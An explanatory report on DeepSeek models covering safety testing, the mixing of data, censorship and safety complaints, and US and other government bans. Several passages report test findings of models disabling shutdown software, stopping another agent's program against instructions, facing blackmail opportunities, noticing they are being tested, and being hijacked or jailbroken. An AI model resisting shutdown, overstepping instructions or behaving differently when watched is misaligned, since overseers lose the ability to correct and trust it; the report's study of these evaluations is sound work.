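Transformer's main complaint was that DeepSeek had published no sign of testing V3.2 for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. Transformer argued that if the company did skip those tests, it was extremely irresponsible even if the model turned out to be harmless, because nobody can recall the weights if a later test shows the model is dangerous. This is right, because a developer that releases models without testing them will find out that one was dangerous only after people have it.

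DeepSeek may have tested its models for "frontier risks" without publishing the results. South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* (2025) reports that it did, citing one unnamed person. Clark objected that DeepSeek had no published policy committing it to run such tests. Unpublished tests might well have helped the company, but outsiders can't check them.

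This changed in November 2026, when Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, published an assessment of the August version of V4 Pro that DeepSeek had paid for. It covered cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), the consultancy designed and ran the tests itself, DeepSeek had no power to review or veto the findings, and the two had agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome. Those terms are good, but a consultancy still has some interest in pleasing a client who might hire it again.

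Concordia found the August version substantially safer than the April version, according to dnoticias.pt's *Modelo de inteligência artificial da DeepSeek resistiu a tentativas de desativação* (2026). But the improvement depends on safeguards that a malicious user with enough technical skill can get around, so it makes little difference against an attacker who downloads the weights.

The help an attacker can get from the model once the safeguards are gone matters more. Techkoll's *Deepseek lät externt bolag testa om flaggskeppet V4 Pro kan undkomma* (2026) reports that Concordia rated V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities below those of leading closed and open models in all five areas it tested. AI wrote the article, though an editor reviews Techkoll's output, so the claim needs checking against Concordia's full report.

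If the ranking is correct, an attacker looking for the most dangerous model he can download would not choose V4 Pro, and DeepSeek would add little to the danger that other open models already pose. But a low ranking would not show that V4 Pro is safe. The leading models of late 2026 are well ahead of GPT-5, and a model can trail all of them and still help someone do serious harm.

The assessment also came late. DeepSeek had been sending its API customers' V4 Pro requests to V4.1-Flash since September, two months before Concordia published.

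### Losing control of the model

Some researchers worry that an AI agent might cause a catastrophe by pursuing a task in ways its operators did not want and preventing them from stopping it. The uplift complaint doesn't cover this danger, because no user has to ask for anything harmful. The risk depends on how the model tends to behave, what it can do, and how much access its operators give it.

Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, tested V4.1-Flash-1017 for such behaviour in October 2026. It ran 34 evaluations through DeepSeek's public API, without funding, free computing or special access from the company, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. Testing started on 4 October, almost two weeks before that version came out, so the early runs presumably covered the older DeepSeek models that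 Fangcun used for comparison.

In one evaluation, the model learned that software was about to shut it down. It disabled the software in 39% of runs. With explicit instructions to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2%.

The drop suggests that the model was not determined to survive, since a model that was would not be expected to give up so readily because of one sentence in its instructions. Fangcun gives a more ordinary explanation, which is that when a task stalls or a shutdown looms, the model's "drive to finish the job can still override caution". In another test, the model stopped a different agent's program to free up memory, despite being told not to interfere with it.

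That explanation is only partly comforting, because the model still resists more than a third of the time if an operator forgets to mention shutdown. Even 2% is too high for an agent with access to anything important. The practical answer is to put the off switch where the agent can't reach it, such as on a separate machine. Fangcun's chief scientist, Dong Yinpeng, told Global Times that training alone is not enough and that operators need outside monitoring while a model is working.

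Concordia's tests of V4 Pro had similar results. The model resisted shutdown in some cases but showed only a "limited capacity" to copy itself or deceive its creators, according to dnoticias.pt. That limit makes the resistance much less dangerous. To cause a catastrophe, a model that disables a shutdown script on a test machine would also have to copy itself elsewhere, obtain computing power and avoid notice. Even V4.1-Flash, the smaller model, is too large to hide on an ordinary laptop.

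Other developers' models have similar faults. Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, told Global Times that the assessment did not reveal problems specific to DeepSeek, and that he hoped to draw attention to problems that large models share. Global Times is state-run and has a reason to print that, but there is also American evidence. In 2025 Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 sometimes sabotaged a script meant to shut it down. Fangcun also found V4.1-Flash-1017 safer than earlier V4 models in several tests, including one that gave it an opportunity for blackmail. In several areas it was close to leading closed models.

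All these results may be too favourable. Fangcun warned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it may behave differently in normal use. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported the same ability in November 2026 in several leading Chinese and Western models, including DeepSeek's and Meta's, according to dnoticias.pt. If a model behaves well only because it has noticed the test, more tests of the same kind won't reveal the problem.

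Open weights make a loss of control harder to correct, because every hospital or company running its own copy of the model would have to notice the problem and shut that copy down.

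## How were the complaints mixed, and did that blur the safety case?

Politicians, government agencies and journalists mixed the complaints about DeepSeek in three ways. They used one word, usually "security" or "safety", for harms to different people. They treated evidence for one complaint as evidence for another. They offered a remedy for one complaint as if it addressed them all. This probably blurred the safety case, meaning the safeguard and uplift complaints, though the evidence is mostly indirect. But the wider alarm about China may have helped persuade the US government to test Chinese models at all.

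### Listing complaints is not mixing them

Critics can reasonably raise several complaints together, as long as each has its own evidence. Soon after R1's release, The Cipher Brief, an American news site on national security, asked Jennifer Ewbank, a former deputy director of the CIA, what worried her about DeepSeek. She named espionage, ideological influence, jailbreaks and competition with China. On espionage, she said that Beijing could compel DeepSeek to hand over data, but that she was not claiming it had. On jailbreaks, she admitted that she had not yet seen the detailed analysis. Her point about data would have been just as strong if her worry about jailbreaks had turned out to be baseless.

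Rick Ledgett, a former deputy director of the National Security Agency, was less careful in the same article. He said the Chinese authorities "absolutely have access" to what people type, but gave no example. He overstated the complaint about data but didn't mix it with others, and he asked for a remedy that fits it, a national privacy law.

### One word for different harms

In March 2025 the Center for Internet Security, an American non-profit, published a briefing on DeepSeek that covered both the unprotected database Wiz found and Cisco's jailbreaks of R1 under the heading "Vulnerabilities". Listing the two together need not mislead anyone, but the shared label obscures that they endanger different people. The database exposed DeepSeek's own users, and DeepSeek closed it within half an hour of hearing from Wiz. A jailbreak endangers whoever the user wants to harm, and DeepSeek cannot fix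 it in copies others have downloaded.

The Center's advice reflects the same confusion. The Center tells organisations to read an app's privacy policy, decide which apps staff may use on business devices, think before uploading data, and assess Chinese-owned apps before adopting them. An organisation that did all four would be better protected against leaks, but just as exposed to a criminal who used R1 to write ransomware.

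NIST also stretched the word "security" when it announced CAISI's evaluation on 30 September 2025. Under the title "Shortcomings and Risks", it reported on cost, performance, adoption, agent hijacking, jailbreaks and Party narratives. The higher cost is a shortcoming, but it hurts only the customer. NIST warned that security faults and censorship might endanger application developers, consumers and national security, but it did not say which fault endangers whom.

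TechRepublic ran the headline *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*, but NIST had not called the models unsafe in its announcement. Someone who reads only that headline can't tell whether DeepSeek might leak their files or help a stranger make a poison.

Early in 2025, CSIS had gone further and proposed a rule that confused the complaints. It suggested that governments outside the United States prohibit AI models that neglect safety, and that they judge safety partly by whether the developer's country can make the developer cooperate with the state without legal process. That is evidence for the data complaint, but under this test it would lower the safety rating of a Chinese model even if the model refused every harmful request.

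CSIS was fairly open about why safety was a convenient ground for complaint. It wrote that America's allies privately recognised the risks but feared angering Beijing, and that DeepSeek's lack of guardrails "presents an opening". The rule would at least apply to models from any country. But a government that took this advice would be talking about safety when its main worry was espionage, and Beijing would have good reason to doubt that government's sincerity the next time it raised a safety problem.

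### Evidence for one complaint, conclusions about another

The clearest example of mixed complaints is a comment by Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, in NIST's announcement. He said that American AI "dominates", that DeepSeek was trailing far behind, and that this weakness "shows why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

Poor performance is a reason to choose another model, but it is not evidence that a model leaks data or slants its answers. It also weakens the uplift complaint, because a less capable model gives an attacker less help. Lutnick could have better supported his charge of danger by citing the hijacking and jailbreak results in the same document. He also generalized from three models made by one company to "foreign AI", which would include models from the French developer Mistral.

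NIST says the evaluation responds to President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, and the plan kept these subjects further apart than the announcement did. According to the text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), part of a database of AI policy documents, three of its instructions bear on DeepSeek:

- Under the heading of free speech, CAISI is to test Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Party talking points.
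- Under national security, CAISI is to test the most advanced models for help with cyberattacks and weapons, "in partnership with frontier AI developers".
- Also under national security, CAISI is to look for vulnerabilities, backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' AI, and to assess how capable and how widely used it is.

The test for Party narratives therefore began as part of an argument that was partly about domestic bias. The instruction just before it limits government purchases to developers whose models are free of "top-down ideological bias". *Trump's Plan for AI*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats the two as related efforts.

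The evaluation of DeepSeek followed the first and third instructions, so it includes adoption figures as well as hijacking and Party narratives. Uplift falls under the second, which concerns companies that cooperate. The plan's rationale is that American models are ahead, so their dangers show what adversaries will have later. That probably explains why the 2025 study had no uplift test. The rationale is sound but incomplete, because testing American models doesn't directly measure the uplift from DeepSeek's. CAISI can also examine DeepSeek's weights without a partnership, since anyone may download them.

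The House Select Committee said in its April 2025 report that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China, manipulates its answers to suit the Party, very probably copied American models, and appears to run on Nvidia chips that the US restricts. From these four findings it concluded that DeepSeek was a serious threat to national security. None of them concerns jailbreaks or dangerous knowledge, so the report supports the data and censorship complaints, to varying degrees, but not the safety case. A politician who cites it to show that DeepSeek could help terrorists is relying on a report that didn't investigate that question.

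Other accounts of the report also dropped some of its cautions. CyberScoop's *House investigation into DeepSeek teases out funding, security realities* quotes the committee's admission that the extent of data transmission "remains unconfirmed", but still states as fact that DeepSeek sends user data to China Mobile. The report claimed that DeepSeek alters or suppresses its answers on politically sensitive topics in 85% of cases. The House Select Committee on China's own press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), changed this to more than 85% of all DeepSeek's responses. In it, the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, called DeepSeek "a weapon in the Chinese Communist Party's arsenal". He was referring to spying, theft and the evasion of export controls, but "weapon" was a confusing word to use in a debate that also covers biological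 weapons.

In September 2025 Representative Haley Stevens asked Jack Clark of Anthropic, in writing, about Chinese firms turning American open-source models into "vehicles for censorship, surveillance, or AI-enabled disinformation", and whether Congress should consider guardrails or licences for open models. She was only listing three worries, but her premise was shaky. She said DeepSeek had adapted R1 from American systems, particularly Meta's Llama, but R1's underlying model was DeepSeek's own V3, as Clark wrote elsewhere in the same document.

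In his reply, Clark wrote that the government should be able to test all advanced models, that DeepSeek had no published safety framework, and that R1-0528 answered questions about producing biological weapons. This evidence supports the safeguard complaint, but the question was about data and political influence, and he did not mention censorship, surveillance or disinformation. He could have repeated a relevant finding from an earlier answer, where he reported Anthropic's biological-weapons results and then wrote, in a separate sentence, that R1 showed consistent bias towards the Party. Listing the two findings together in that answer was harmless, because he drew no conclusion about one from the other.

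In one online discussion, a commenter mixed up two safety tests, presenting Cisco's jailbreak percentages as Anthropic's results on biological weapons. Another reader replied that a news article had mentioned both tests, that Amodei had given no figures for Anthropic's, and that Cisco's figures were not specifically about biological weapons. The commenter then corrected the post.

The commenter's mistake suggested that R1 was worse than American models on the most dangerous subject. Cisco's 50 requests came from six categories, including harassment and misinformation, and only one category covered chemical and biological weapons. That category had about eight requests if Cisco's random sample happened to be even. According to the reader who corrected the mistake, Cisco's breakdown showed that R1, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o all did equally badly in it.

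**Bans as evidence of censorship.** By August 2026, government restrictions on DeepSeek were being cited in support of the censorship complaint. The Free Press Journal's *DeepSeek AI Faces Global Trust Concerns Over China's Censorship & Information Controls*, an agency summary of an East Asia Forum article, reports that censorship makes many governments distrust Chinese models, and notes that Australia, Taiwan and Italy have barred DeepSeek from government systems. However, the Italian regulator acted under privacy law, and CSIS attributes the Australian and Taiwanese restrictions to worries about how the app handles data. The restrictions are evidence that these governments took the data complaint seriously, but they are weak evidence of what the governments thought of the censorship.

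**From missing safeguards to added ability.** This error also occurs within the safety case itself. CSIS wrote that American models had made cyberattacks more efficient without enabling new kinds of attack. It then claimed that DeepSeek, having no guardrails, lets people with no technical expertise produce working malware from scratch. Its evidence was that R1 is easy to jailbreak and that criminals were already using it to write programs that steal passwords. The first point supports the complaint about safeguards and the second shows that criminals use R1, but neither shows that it lets people carry out attacks they couldn't have managed without it.

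### One remedy for everything

After describing jailbreaks, malware, weak encryption and Chinese intelligence law, CSIS asked President Trump to ban DeepSeek under the law that Congress had passed to deal with TikTok. Banning the app would help with the data complaint but would do very little about the criminals described in the same article, who can use weights they have already downloaded. CSIS also proposed keeping a government role in working out which models help cyberattackers most, which fits the criminal problem better. But it presented the ban as an answer to "the threat that DeepSeek poses here", treating the data and criminal problems as a single threat.

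The House Select Committee wanted to stop federal agencies from buying or using Chinese AI models. Most of its evidence about data concerned DeepSeek's website and app, but the proposed ban would cover every Chinese model, including one that an agency runs on its own isolated server. A government might still have reasons for such a ban, like the fear that a model is a sleeper agent, but it would need to argue for them separately.

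In April 2026 the House again combined the complaints, this time in a joint investigation by its homeland security and China committees into DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) starts with distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. The chairmen say that Chinese companies copy American models this way and leave out the safeguards, so terrorists and criminals may get the copies. They then raise Communist Party narratives and the danger that American companies will come to depend on Chinese suppliers.

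They first wrote to two American companies. Anysphere reportedly built its Cursor coding model on one from Moonshot, and Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. The letters make sense as questions about dependence and customers' data, though the risk to that data depends on who runs the model. But they make no sense as a response to terrorism, because a terrorist could still download Qwen if Airbnb stopped using it.

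Defenders of Chinese models make the same mistake in reverse. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that CTGT, a San Francisco company, trained a new model on the output of DeepSeek's V4 Flash and found that it did not always inherit the censorship. When asked about Uyghur detention camps, a DeepSeek model replied that there was no evidence they existed, while a model distilled from it answered that evidence showed the state had held Uyghurs in them. Jane Horvath, a lawyer and former chief privacy officer at Apple, told Semafor that the research "calls into question whether it makes sense to ban these models".

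CTGT's work on censorship bears only on bans that rest on censorship. A franker answer about Xinjiang is no evidence that the distilled model refuses harmful requests or resists hijacking. CTGT may have solved the censorship problem completely, but a company would still have to check for the other problems.

### How mixing could weaken the safety case

Faults common to many models can be mistaken for specifically Chinese ones. CSIS wrote that GPT-4o had "blocked 86 percent" of the harmful prompts in Cisco's test and Google's Gemini 64%. It appears to have read the figures backwards, since ITPro gives them as the percentages of jailbreak attempts that succeeded. The mistaken reading made DeepSeek's weakness look almost unique, and CSIS blamed it on the Chinese Communist Party's desire for speed and influence. Meta's Llama, which the Party had no part in developing, did nearly as badly.

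This mistake takes pressure off other developers. If people see weak safeguards as a Chinese problem, they have little reason to question American companies that publish weights. The AI Action Plan, as AGORA reproduces it, says the government should support open-weight models and let developers decide whether to release them. That may be good policy, but policymakers need to know that people can strip the safeguards from American weights too.

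Within days of R1's release, privacy and consumer advocates were complaining about this kind of double standard. Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told TIME that valid concerns about DeepSeek's data practices "are present in U.S. AI products, too". Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America predicted that American firms would use DeepSeek as an argument against regulation. He had some reason to, since David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, had already said R1 showed that Trump was right to revoke President Biden's executive order on AI. Sacks's comment is direct evidence that politicians used DeepSeek to argue against AI regulation at home. But his argument was that America needed to compete, and he could have made it even if nobody had confused the four complaints.

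Mixing the complaints could also make American hosting look like a solution to all of them. A manager who has heard that DeepSeek is "unsafe because it sends data to China" may reasonably conclude that a copy hosted in Virginia is safe. American hosting does largely resolve the data complaint, but CAISI ran the weights itself, so the faults it found come with the download, wherever the model is hosted. In CAISI's hijacking tests, according to TechRepublic, agents using R1 tried to send out the codes that protect a login in 37% of cases, against 4% for American models.

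There is a little evidence about what companies worry about. Cyril Gorlla, CTGT's chief executive, told Semafor that financial firms were hesitant about Chinese models partly because censorship might distort answers, such as those about the risks of Chinese property. He also said American officials' larger fear was that widespread use would gradually lead society to adopt Beijing's view of the world. Gorlla sells customised models, so he has an interest in how people see these fears. If he is right, both groups are thinking first about censorship, which has little to do with whether the model would help someone carry out an attack.

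Finally, mixing the complaints gives Beijing an easy reply. When the Commerce Secretary introduces a test as "American vs. adversary AI" and publishes the jailbreak results next to a score for Party propaganda, a Chinese official can dismiss the whole document as politics. The Chinese denial in the South Korean case, described earlier, is not an example of this, because it concerned data collection rather than jailbreaks. DeepSeek itself admitted R1's weakness to jailbreaks in its *Nature* paper.

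None of these critics or officials cites a poll or an experiment on how mixed complaints affect what people believe, so their accounts don't show how large the effect is. It would not be hard to measure. Researchers could give one group of readers NIST's announcement and another group the same findings sorted by who is harmed, then ask both whether an American-hosted copy of R1 would refuse to help with an attack. If many more of the first group said yes, the announcement would have misled them about the point that matters most for safety.

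### The case for combining the complaints

The complaints can also be separated too sharply. If several faults share a cause, evidence of one is some evidence of the others. DeepSeek left a database open to anyone, switched off a standard protection in its iPhone app, and released models that were vulnerable to nearly every jailbreak. A hospital that knew only about the database would be right to expect poor workmanship elsewhere. That inference justifies suspicion of the company's next product, but a test of that product would override it.

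Hijacking is both a security and a safety problem. The cause is a fault in how the model behaves, but it looks like a data problem because the user loses files or passwords. NIST used the word "security" correctly when it put hijacking in that category. A hospital choosing a model to handle its incoming mail needs its privacy office and its AI specialists to look at the same result.

The political argument for combining complaints is that many people in Washington will support AI testing for one reason, but few will support it for every reason. Some members of Congress care about Chinese spying, others about propaganda and a few about biological weapons. A body that tests for all of these has more supporters than one that tests only for catastrophes. The Republican chairman and the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee released the DeepSeek report together (House Select Committee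 on the CCP Democrats, *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Release Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek*, 2025), and such joint reports are valuable to anyone who wants a law passed.

Clark, whose company has long argued for safety testing, told Congress he was "very supportive" of the instruction for CAISI to test foreign adversaries' systems. In the same answers he asked Congress to make CAISI permanent by law, pay for specialists, and give it access to classified computers. He also wanted it to test American models. The hearing was about the Chinese Communist Party, but it gave him an opportunity to pursue these broader aims.

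The argument has some force, because the coalition produced real safety evidence. CAISI's comparisons of jailbreaks and hijacking are among the best published on DeepSeek, and later versions showed that another Chinese model could do better. But it is hard to say how much of this work depended on alarm about China. CAISI existed before R1, as the AI Safety Institute, and had agreed in August 2024 to test Anthropic's models.

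A coalition also tends to get the tests its members agree on. CAISI's published work on DeepSeek covers capability, cost, Chinese Communist Party narratives, jailbreaks and hijacking. It has not published a test of whether the models make anyone more able to cause mass harm, which is the test that people worried mainly about catastrophe should have asked for.

### Is DeepSeek dangerous or just immature?

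*The Frontier Illusion*, a post from the Internet Governance Project in the first months after R1, explains several of the faults differently. It argues that leading countries overestimate how fast a newcomer is catching up and take good results on a few measures as proof that it has caught up. On this view, DeepSeek's safety and reliability are weak because the company was a latecomer with few staff and a small budget, so it put performance first and left everything else for later.

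The post makes a comparison with new carmakers, which usually compete on price, power and design and take longer to become safe and reliable. It supports this with faults that have no obvious connection to China. In one study, 14.3% of R1's answers contained made-up information, compared with 3.9% for V3, the model it was built on. At different times, R1 also produced claims that OpenAI had set its guidelines and that its name was Claude. Neither claim would benefit an intelligence service, so haste is a much better explanation.

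Chinese law requires the censorship, and it takes deliberate effort, so immaturity does not explain it. Immaturity has also become a weaker explanation for the poor safeguards, because by 2026 DeepSeek was no longer new and V4 Pro was still easy to jailbreak. The safeguards stayed poor for more than a year while DeepSeek's models improved in most other ways, so the company has probably decided that other things matter more.

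The Internet Governance Project was less forgiving on privacy. It called DeepSeek's failure to meet data-protection law "legitimate grounds for regulatory scrutiny" and rejected the idea that governments were simply treating DeepSeek as another TikTok. It argued that TikTok had generally obeyed privacy law in most countries, and that the United States had to pass a new law to ban it. South Korea used an existing law and asked only that DeepSeek comply. A good way to tell enforcement from politics is to check whether the regulator can name the rule the company broke and say what would fix the problem.

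The post wrongly extends this to "many countries". It fits Italy and South Korea, but Australia and Taiwan restricted DeepSeek on official devices for national security reasons, and better privacy terms would not necessarily have ended those restrictions. The author was right to defend the Korean case and to doubt the general alarm, but those arguments concern different complaints.

### The safety complaint on its own

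Fangcun AI's tests of V4.1-Flash-1017 in October 2026 are a rare example of the safety complaint made on its own. According to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, the group tested whether the model would exceed its instructions, evade oversight or manipulate people. The tests did not cover party narratives or the storage of users' data. The model's resistance to being shut down would be just as much a fault in a model made in California.

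Fangcun is a Beijing group, so its findings are hard to dismiss as serving American policy. They also concern a widely used product. Fangcun said that V4.1-Flash-1017 was the most-used model in its first week on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many companies' models.

DeepSeek did not immediately answer Reuters' questions, but in November Concordia AI, another Chinese group, published the assessment that DeepSeek had paid for. The company was evidently willing to undergo a safety test on some terms. That doesn't prove that Americans had deterred it earlier by mixing their complaints, since a Chinese company might prefer a Chinese tester for many reasons, including language and law.

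A narrow focus on safety also has drawbacks. A Chinese group would find it risky to publish a study of how DeepSeek censors Tiananmen, so safety may be the only one of the four complaints that such a group can press openly. Reuters called even this safety assessment unusual. Fangcun's published results mostly concern what an agent does when its work stalls or somebody tries to stop it, so they leave the uplift complaint as open as CAISI did.

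## What do government bans on DeepSeek cover?

Government bans on DeepSeek cover official devices and networks. In the United States, they also cover the products that agencies and their contractors buy and use. Private individuals can still use the app at home and download the model weights.

The first measures were device bans, which forbid public employees to use DeepSeek on government devices or networks. In July 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security went further and issued an exclusion and removal order, which bars civilian agencies from buying DeepSeek's products and requires them to remove any already installed.

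### Device bans

The Pentagon's Defense Information Systems Agency began blocking DeepSeek on 28 January 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) reports that three South Korean ministries also blocked it that February. By 18 February, the executive branches of Texas, New York and Virginia had also restricted its use, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025), a blog post by the law firm Covington & Burling.

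| Date | Who acted | What the ban covers | Stated ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | US Navy | Use by its members | – |
| 28 January 2025 | Defense Information Systems Agency | Access to DeepSeek | – |
| Early 2025 | Taiwan | Official devices | National security, mainly how the app handles data |
| Early 2025 | Australia | Official devices | National security, mainly how the app handles data |
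| February 2025 | South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries | Government computers | Data collection and possible leaks |
| By 18 February 2025 | Texas, New York and Virginia | State devices | – |
| 2025 | US Commerce Department | All equipment issued to staff | Keeping the department's systems safe |

A dash marks a ban that NDTV Profit or KSL's *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* lists without giving a reason. NDTV Profit also mentions a ban at NASA, and KSL mentions one in Tennessee, but neither gives a date. None of the reasons in the table concerns what a model might help someone do.

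Some bans cover more people than others. The Commerce Department told its staff by email that access to DeepSeek was "broadly prohibited" on government equipment and that they should not open its apps or websites, according to ARPU's *US Commerce Department Bans China Based AI DeepSeek on Government Devices*, which relays a Reuters report. According to Inside Global Tech, one state's executive order also covers contractors who use state-owned or leased equipment and anyone who uses the state's wireless networks. A visitor who opened the app on a state office's Wi-Fi would break that rule, but could comply by switching to mobile data.

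News outlets often publish lists of countries that have "banned" DeepSeek, and these lists contain mistakes. Cybernews' *US bans DeepSeek AI products from federal agencies* includes Italy among the countries that forbid government officials to use it. Italy's best-known measure is its privacy regulator's order that the company stop processing Italian users' data, which protects everyone in the country. Cybernews also lists a ban in Belgium and restrictions in Canada, the Czech Republic, India and the Netherlands, but its account of Italy is a reason to check those too.

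South Korea took two separate measures in the same month. Government ministries blocked DeepSeek on their own computers, and the privacy regulator had the company suspend new downloads for the public. Downloads resumed in April 2025, so listing South Korea only as having banned DeepSeek could mislead readers about whether the public can download it.

Even the US Navy's ban is unclear. TIME reported the ban in January 2025, but The Insider, a Russian news site relaying a Bloomberg report, describes guidance against using open AI systems for official work. That guidance would cover more models than DeepSeek's, but it may be less strict than a ban.

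### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress from both parties proposed laws to ban DeepSeek on government devices. One Senate bill, S. 765, would have given the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal agencies, 60 days to write standards requiring executive agencies to remove DeepSeek. According to CongressDocket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*, the bill covered the DeepSeek application, or any successor application or service, from High Flyer, the Chinese investment firm behind DeepSeek, or a company High Flyer owns.

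That definition fits the app well but the weights less well, because when an American cloud company runs a copy of the weights, the American company is providing the service. The drafters seem to have had the complaint about data security in mind.

Until the Homeland Security order, civilian agencies decided for themselves whether to block models like DeepSeek, according to CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, which suggests that no law had required them to do so. But in December 2025 Congress passed a law targeting the use of DeepSeek in the intelligence agencies' national security systems, according to a TechCrunch report cited in Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026).

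Bills introduced in Georgia and Kansas in early 2025 would have barred DeepSeek and other Chinese AI models from state devices. If the worry is Chinese law, this is more consistent than banning DeepSeek alone, because the law also applies to DeepSeek's competitors in China.

### How an exclusion and removal order works

The Homeland Security order is based on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, or FASCSA. Congress passed the Act after the department ordered agencies in 2017 to stop using products from Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software. The Act addresses the risk that a product inside a government computer system could be used against the government.

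It set up the Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency body, to investigate suppliers and recommend action. The Council assesses each supplier using a list of factors that it can expand, and works with the intelligence agencies to judge the threat, according to National Law Review. It can recommend excluding a supplier from future purchases, removing its products from existing systems, or both.

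The Secretary of Homeland Security decides on these recommendations for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for defence systems and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies. Each may adopt, change or decline a recommendation. Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion And Removal Order Against Acronis AG*, by the law firm Mayer Brown, notes that the government publishes the orders but not the recommendations behind them. Outsiders therefore can't read the Council's own analysis of DeepSeek.

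The Council must notify the supplier of a recommendation and give it 30 days to respond. The supplier can appeal to a federal court in Washington within 60 days of receiving notice of an order. If publication in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, counts as that notice, DeepSeek has until 19 December 2026 to appeal.

Officials had hardly used the Act before. They issued the first order only in September 2025, seven years after it became law, when the Director of National Intelligence excluded Acronis, a Swiss backup and security software company. The Act therefore isn't specific to AI or to China, and it doesn't require anyone to show that a product endangers the public.

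### What the Homeland Security order requires

Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, signed Exclusion and Removal Order #2026-01 on 24 July 2026. The department made it public on 19 October and published it in the Federal Register the next day, according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems*. Agencies had by then been under the order for almost three months. CyberScoop dates Mullin's letter to 26 June and Cybernews dates it to 26 July, but Bot Mutiny, which gives the fullest account of the notice, also gives 24 July.

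Agencies must exclude DeepSeek and its affiliates from purchasing, including from the approved-product lists and online marketplaces that officials use. They must also immediately remove the companies' products, and third-party products built on DeepSeek's, from their systems unless they obtain an exception.

The order applies to whatever DeepSeek makes, so it covers both the version of V4.1-Flash that the company announced in September and the October update, although Mullin signed the order before either came out.

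An agency that wants an exception must ask in writing within 60 days of the order. It can ask for a full exemption, permission to skip some required steps, or more time, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products*. The request must name the product, describe what the agency will do instead to reduce the risk, and give a compelling reason, such as harm to an essential function of the agency or to the national interest. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the same department, approves or rejects requests.

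CyberScoop writes that agencies must apply "60 days in advance", but the passage that Bot Mutiny quotes from the order sets a deadline after issuance. Counted from 24 July, the 60 days ended on 22 September, four weeks before publication. Bot Mutiny points out that the notice doesn't specify how to count the 60 days. An agency that discovers in November that a contractor's tool runs on DeepSeek may have missed its chance to apply, although the Secretary will review the whole order within a year and annually after that.

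The exceptions also matter for safety research. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, a civilian agency, and runs DeepSeek's weights on its own cloud servers. Read literally, the order would require CAISI to delete the weights or obtain an exception. CAISI would have a strong case for an exception, since the president's AI Action Plan tells it to evaluate Chinese models. It also tested V4 Pro in 2026 despite the Commerce Department's device ban, so the department evidently found a way to allow testing. But a removal order with no exception for testing would make it harder for the government to find out how dangerous the next model is.

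### Contractors, soldiers and spies

The order also affects companies that work for civilian agencies. Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that standard clauses in many federal contracts require a contractor to make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether it has supplied DeepSeek products to the government or used them in carrying out the contract. The inquiry must also cover products from subcontractors. A company that finds any must report them within three business days and may not use DeepSeek in its civilian government work from then on.

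The order places no duties on individuals or on private businesses without such a contract, and it doesn't cover a federal employee's own computer at home, according to TechRadar's *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*.

Soldiers and spies are not allowed to use DeepSeek, although TechRadar's statement that military and intelligence organisations "remain excluded" could suggest that they are exempt from the ban. The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) and the Director of National Intelligence have issued their own orders against DeepSeek, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026). Both orders appear in a spreadsheet on the government's contracting website, and neither gives reasons.

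Crowell & Moring, a law firm that advises contractors, notes that the civilian order is the broadest of the three because it includes products developed using DeepSeek's products. The Agriculture Department would have to remove a coding tool built on DeepSeek from its network, but the order for the Pentagon apparently wouldn't cover the same tool, even though the Pentagon has more secrets to protect. Other defence rules might cover it, but the published orders don't explain the difference.

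### Products "developed using DeepSeek implementations"

The most far-reaching words in the civilian order concern "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". They could cover several quite different things:

- an American company's chatbot that sends its users' questions to DeepSeek's API
- an unaltered copy of the weights that an American cloud company runs
- a retrained model, such as Perplexity's R1 1776
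- a new model trained on DeepSeek's answers, like the one CTGT built from V4 Flash
- ordinary software containing code that a DeepSeek model wrote

The first case is the clearest because users' text goes to DeepSeek. The last is the hardest because ITPro's *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* interprets the order as covering any technology "built with the aid of" DeepSeek's models. If so, the order might forbid a payroll program because a subcontractor's programmer once used V4 Pro to write one function for it.

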